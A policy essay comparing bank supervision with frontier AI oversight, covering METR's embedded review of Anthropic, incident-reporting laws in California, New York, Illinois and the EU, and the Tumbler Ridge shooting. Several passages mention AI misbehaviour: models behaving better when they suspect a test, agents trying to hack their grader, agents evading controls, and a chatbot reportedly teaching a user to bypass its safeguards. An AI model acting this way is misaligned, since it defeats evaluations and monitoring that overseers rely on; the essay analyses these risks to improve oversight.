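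The internal data included measures of training, computing power, headcount and AI use, as well as Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". A year earlier, Anthropic had shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report with METR for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

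| METR's access | Material |
|---|---|
| Saw and could discuss in public | Benchmark results, including those for unreleased models |
| Saw but could not describe in public | Key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and forecasts |
| Did not examine | How Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety; the unreleased models in direct use |

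*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR never asked to try the unreleased models. METR had planned to check how computing power was divided, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, though METR received more access than it had expected.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could accelerate other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

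METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The public can follow the benchmark part of this argument, which found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders can't tell how much the redacted evidence should move them from 1.4 towards 2, so they have to rely on METR's judgment.

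The public still learned something from METR's private access. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, but it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

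### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He cited banking as a precedent, because some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and training. The banking record supports this proposal, since an outsider who read only finished reports would not have found the internal memos at U.S. Bank or TD.

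*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors. Supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't opt out of their examinations, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also has close ties to the industry. It takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at those companies. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

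In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

The critics are right that METR lacks a bank examiner's legal power. A bank couldn't have cancelled an examiner's check of its computing budget halfway through, and METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The criticism of METR's independence is less convincing as a prediction of what it would publish. METR has found one Anthropic report inadequately supported, disputed part of another, and told readers about the redactions and the cancelled check. Bank examiners usually have to keep their findings confidential, so in this respect the public learns more from METR.

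Giving examiners a legal right to information doesn't guarantee that they will get it. Staff at U.S. Bank hid the alert caps from an examiner who was entitled to know about them. But the legal right makes concealment an offence as well as a breach of trust.

In November, Amodei proposed putting testing, auditing and embedded evaluators into law (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). That would answer the objection about opting out if evaluators could also decide which records to see. If the company still decided, the law would change little. Evaluators would also need many more people. Mowshowitz supports having Congress subpoena the full report, which would be a quicker remedy for the redactions.

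### When a small change is not small

Some bankers told US regulators in 2021 that they had delayed or abandoned model improvements to avoid a new validation. Lighter checks for small changes made sense because banks could usually tell which changes were small. For example, lowering the limit in a cash rule affects only alerts about cash, and a bank can count the extra alerts beforehand. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance therefore lets the timing of validation depend on how often and how much a model changes.

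With a frontier model, the amount of work that went into a change is a much less reliable indicator of its effect. A fault confined to the software that selects words produced random anomalies in Claude's output in 2025. A developer therefore has to measure a change by comparing how the old and new versions behave.

A model's awareness of tests can also distort that comparison. Suppose the old version suspects a test half the time and misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real. The new version suspects a test 96% of the time and misbehaves in 3% of the tasks it takes to be real. If neither misbehaves when it suspects a test, the measured rate falls from 1% to 0.12%, even though the new version misbehaves more often when it takes a task to be real. An evaluator who sees such a drop should check whether the rate of suspicion has changed before concluding that the model has improved.

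The banks' rule for when to check a model applies almost unchanged to frontier AI. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a bank normally validates a model before first using it. A frontier model's first use comes before its release, when the developer's employees start working with it. METR's assessment recorded when each model became available to most Anthropic staff, and Brinsa notes that by then a model may already be helping to build its successor. If developers tested thoroughly only before a public release, they would start too late.

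Amodei also wants evaluators to examine the training process as well as the finished models. This could save a lot of repeated work if new models arrive every few months. Evaluators would still have to test each model, because a process that worked well last time may produce something unexpected.

The lesson about delay applies only partly to more capable AI. When a bank postponed a better detection rule, the delay mainly helped launderers. Delaying a more capable AI model can help, and Amodei argues that developers should slow down so that safety work can catch up. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training for this reason. It makes sense to let a developer repair a monitor or remove a permission after a quick check, but to require a full check before the developer gives a model more authority. If an update combines such a fix with more authority,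 the developer should probably split it or wait for the full check.

### Rules that don't depend on the word "model"

The US definition of a model lasted from 2011 to 2026, and its replacement left out generative and agentic AI. Supervisors had defined models by technique, and banks then began to consider software that writes text and takes actions. Definitions become outdated quickly when technology changes faster than regulators revise the rules. This is even more true of frontier AI, where METR's main benchmark implies that the past year brought about as much progress as two years at the earlier pace.

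Testing a single model can already miss some risks. Amodei describes the agents in the Hugging Face incident as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective", which an evaluator might have missed by testing one agent alone. The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends that banks also assess the combined risk from models that interact or rely on the same data and assumptions.

Rules that apply when a model is released have a similar gap. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercially released models, but a rule limited to those models would not cover a powerful model that only employees use.

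Defining systems by their capabilities seems more robust, but capabilities are hard to measure. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models score so high that the tests no longer register much improvement. Its estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data. If a rule took effect when the pace of progress doubled, a company could defend an estimate below the threshold while its regulator defended one above it.

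The OCC's 2026 framework for bank examiners suggests a better basis for deciding which systems a rule covers: the authority a system has and the harm it could do. A rule for frontier AI could cover any system that can spend money, run code outside a test environment or help train its successor, whatever its developer calls it. This list would also need updating, but probably less often than a description of the technology.

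Broad rules have drawbacks, as the bank with 60 monitoring rules discovered. These should be smaller here if the rule applies only to the few companies that train the most capable systems. A sensible default would be to treat a new kind of system as covered until the authorities decide otherwise. The American agencies did nearly the opposite in their 2026 guidance.

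## Which lessons about reporting duties and penalties apply to AI developers

Some rules now require AI developers to report serious incidents to the government. Among banks, defensive filing (reporting mainly to protect themselves) grew when failing to report could be far worse for a bank than reporting, the law was vague about when a report was required, banks seldom learned which reports had helped, and a great many firms were filing. In the US, these conditions mostly don't hold for AI incidents, largely because developers have to report their own failures, while banks report their customers. The conditions apply much more to requests that developers report dangerous users to the police.

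### Who has to report what

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and a death or injury results;
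- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a loss of control over a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

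New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions. The text of New York's RAISE Act is in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 27 March 2026. The act puts a new office in the Department of Financial Services in charge, the same department that made bank directors certify their monitoring programs. Illinois's SB 315 is the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

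The EU requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to its AI Office, which oversees these models (activeMind.legal's *Article 55*). A code of practice supplies the details, but providers may show that they comply in another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Under the code, a single death is enough to require a report, even if the model contributed only indirectly.

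| | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to believe, that one has occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has facts to believe that one has occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
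| EU | Serious incident, including one death | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

### Silence costs little in the US

The state fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report, but these laws set no fine if they don't. A $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue even for the smallest company that can be fined. New York originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

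Such a cut can lead developers to report fewer events. In the banking example, the bank's filing threshold was the cost of a report divided by the expected penalty, or 0.1%. Suppose a developer's report takes $50,000 of engineers' and lawyers' time, and there is a 10% chance that the state discovers an unreported incident and imposes the maximum fine. If the maximum fine is $10 million, the expected penalty is $1 million, and a developer that cares only about its own costs reports any event with more than a 5% chance of legally counting as an incident. If the maximum fine is $1 million, that threshold rises to 50%.

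These numbers are invented, and the real cost of a report is probably higher. Unlike a bank that reports the car wash, a developer that reports an incident draws attention to itself. Federal law also protects banks from civil liability for filing, but the California and Illinois acts don't protect developers in this way. Both acts exempt the reports from public records laws. But the Illinois act requires developers to send each report to the emergency management agency and to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for the fines.

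The risk of lawsuits gives developers a reason to report disasters. The state acts leave other legal duties in place, so a developer that hid a disaster could be sued for far more than the fine. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the RAISE Act doesn't let private individuals sue over violations of the act itself, but it also doesn't limit remedies under existing law.

California also protects employees who handle incident risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on how the company is handling their complaint, and directors must normally see the complaints at least once a quarter. At U.S. Bank, by contrast, a manager hid the alert caps from the chief executive. If these protections raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 50%, the threshold in the example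 would fall from 50% to 10%, the same effect as a fivefold increase in the fine.

### Incidents that don't count

The first three kinds of incident in the state laws require actual harm. If someone stole the complete weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until it led to a death or injury. The authorities will mostly receive reports about disasters they could have learned of from the news. These reports would add detail but give little warning.

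The fourth kind, deception by the model, doesn't require an injury and is the most useful for learning about problems early. It is also the vaguest, because the laws don't specify how much a catastrophic risk has to increase before the increase is "material". Vague wording combined with heavy penalties made banks report to be safe. With light penalties, the same vagueness lets a developer's lawyers conclude that no report is necessary.

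An incident like the one involving Hugging Face, in which agents tried to hack into their grader, could count only as deception if nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion. The developer could argue that the agents were trying to get a better score and that the incident did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. A regulator could reasonably disagree, but it would have to know about the incident first.

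A developer can also avoid a duty to report by not looking for incidents. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, which rewards a slow internal investigation. In New York and Illinois, the period starts once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so delaying a formal conclusion doesn't extend the deadline. None of these periods starts if nobody examines the logs. U.S. Bank's managers similarly avoided bad news when they stopped their below-threshold tests.

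The states partly address this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they identify incidents, and by fining those that don't follow it. But each developer writes its own framework, so a company that promises little can easily comply. The EU's approach is stronger on this point. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission wants developers to track relevant information before anything goes wrong, because early signs of an incident are easily lost.

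### What Illinois's auditors will check

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Auditors are entitled to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, which is a firmer right than METR had at Anthropic. The developer can still require them to read the material on its premises and forbid copies.

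However, the audit covers the act's section on safety frameworks, not its section on incident reports. An auditor can check whether a developer follows its own process for identifying incidents, but the act doesn't explicitly require anyone to compare the developer's internal incident log with its reports to the state. That comparison would take little work, and it resembles the check of ledgers against monitored transactions that would have exposed most of TD's gap.

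Illinois's required audits do not cover incident reporting, but the state will let developers comply through a federal regime instead only if that regime requires independent audits of incident reporting too. The legislature could fix the omission by extending the state's audits to the reporting section.

### Four reports a day

The states must review the reports developers send and publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. They don't have to tell a developer whether its report was useful. Banks had to guess whether their reports were useful for the same reason, but the lack of feedback matters less with so few companies involved. If ten developers each filed 100 reports a year, an agency would receive about four per working day. Its staff could read every one and telephone the developer with questions.

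In Takáts's model, excess reports do harm because the government can't tell the important ones from the rest. This problem is unlikely at four reports a day. US states could therefore raise the fines and also require developers to report thefts of model weights and serious near misses, with much less risk of harmful over-reporting than bank regulators ran. Members of the public may also send in reports, possibly many, but the agencies don't have to read them.

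Banking may not be the best model for reports about a firm's own failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) instead examines nine safety-critical industries to work out how US authorities and companies could divide the tasks of incident reporting.

Over-reporting is more likely in the EU, where a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. If it expected a fine of €60 million, with the same 10% chance of discovery, and a report cost €50,000, its threshold for reporting would be below 1%.

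The EU trigger is also much wider. Suppose 50 million Europeans use a chatbot and one in 10,000 of them dies by suicide in a year. That is 5,000 deaths even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. If a tenth of these people had told the chatbot about their despair, the developer might learn of several hundred possible cases. It would have no good way to tell which ones, if any, its model had influenced, so a cautious lawyer would report them all.

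The European Commission could reduce the problem by explaining what "indirect involvement" means. Its draft guidance on serious incidents (European Commission (2025)) covered high-risk AI systems but not the reporting duty for general-purpose models. The Commission has since published a reporting template for those models (MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*), which should at least make the reports easier to compare. It gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so it is too early to tell how many reports developers will file.

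### The account behind the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before taking her own life. OpenAI's safety team had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after conversations about gun violence, but the company did not alert police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting.

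The province sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. Relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, it alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has tested the claims or ever applied this duty to warn to an AI company.

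Altman has apologised publicly. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised afterwards. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province's attorney general also complains that the company refused to share the chat history. A journalist who obtained some of the conversations found that the chatbot had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, and the Canadian government said this raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

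None of the three state laws would have required a report before or after the attack. Eight deaths are far below the threshold of more than 50, and nobody had stolen the model or lost control of it. After a similar attack in Europe, a developer following the EU code would have ten days to report the deaths to the AI Office once it knew its model was involved, but the report would come too late to protect the victims.

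### Should developers have to call the police?

There is a clear case for a duty to report. A chatbot company may be the only one to learn of a planned attack, and an attack on a school is much more serious than four cash deposits just under $10,000. Without a legal duty, the decision rests with executives who also have to think about bad publicity and customers' trust. If the allegations against OpenAI are true, the people who knew most about the account wanted to call the police and were overruled.

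One argument against requiring AI developers to report threats is privacy, which Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, sets against the responsibility to report. People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, including violent thoughts they will never act on. Some would stop if they expected to be reported to the police, and a few of those might have been talked out of violence. Developers might also report novelists who ask about murder for their books.

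The other objection is that false alarms would outnumber correct ones because such attackers are so rare. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 100 are planning a mass killing. Its software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users.

| | People planning an attack | Others | Share of cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 90 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
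| Still of concern after human review | 81 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 13 |

The second row assumes that trained reviewers clear 99% of the innocent users and wrongly clear 10% of the others. Police could handle about 1,080 referrals a year spread over many countries, and one correct referral in 13 is a good rate for a crime this serious. If they received a hundred thousand unreviewed flags instead, officers would mostly visit the homes of harmless people. The value of a reporting duty therefore depends heavily on whether it leaves companies a reason to review cases carefully.

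A large penalty for failing to report could remove that reason. Suppose a referral costs the company $500, and failing to report someone who then attacks carries a 10% chance of a $100 million penalty. The company would save money on average by referring anyone with more than a one in 20,000 chance of being an attacker. Even the people flagged by the software, before any review, are well above that threshold, so the company could skip the review and send every flag to the police.

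Fear of losing customers might stop a company from making careless referrals. If each referral cost the company $50,000 in lost trust, the threshold for referral would rise to one in 200, and only the reviewed cases would meet it. Bank law weakens this restraint by keeping reports secret from customers and protecting banks from liability for filing them. If lawmakers copied both rules for chatbots, careless referrals would cost companies less. It would be safer to protect only referrals that a trained person has reviewed.

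Courts should also be wary of hindsight. OpenAI's staff saw the June 2025 flag among other flagged accounts, though it looks like an obvious warning now. To judge the decision fairly, a court would need to know how many accounts the company banned over violence around that time, how many it referred to the police, and how this one compared with those it did not refer. The same information would help a legislature decide what should trigger a duty to report.

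The effect of a reporting duty would depend heavily on how its trigger is worded. About eight months passed between the flag and the attack, so a duty limited to imminent danger might not have applied. A duty to refer credible plans for serious violence, however distant, would have been more likely to cover the case but would also produce more false alarms.

US bank examiners offer a useful model for enforcing a reporting duty, since they are supposed to look mainly at a bank's process and leave reasonable individual decisions alone. A developer could name an officer to handle referrals and record the reasons for each decision not to refer a case. An outside reviewer could examine a random sample of those decisions. The police would need to tell the developer which referrals had proved useful, but law enforcement has rarely done this for banks.

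### Protection for honest tests

In 2018, US bank agencies promised not to automatically hold a pilot's findings against a bank's existing system. A similar promise could help AI developers improve their monitoring. Suppose a developer runs a new monitor over six months of old logs and finds 40 cases in which agents evaded its controls. It should report any that qualify as incidents. But if a state could use those findings to fine the developer for missing the cases earlier, the developer would have been better off not running the test.

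Lawmakers have enacted only small parts of such protection. California, New York and Illinois exempt developers from penalties for misleading statements about risk if the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. These exemptions don't cover what a developer finds when it tests a new monitor. A state could also promise not to fine a developer for past misses that it discovers through its own tests and reports promptly. The promise should lapse if the developer then does nothing, as TD did after comparing its old and new systems.

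The protection should cover trials of monitoring tools, not trials of new models, because a capable model can do damage during the trial itself.

Credit for good tools already exists in a limited form in the EU. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a developer has made under a code of practice (European Commission's *Article 101*). This rewards developers for promises, which are easy to count. FinCEN's proposed credit could reward banks for filing more reports. Rewarding AI developers for having few recorded incidents would be a similar mistake, since the easiest way to record fewer is to stop looking for them. A regulator could instead have outsiders plant misbehaviour in a developer's logs and base the credit on how much the monitor catches.
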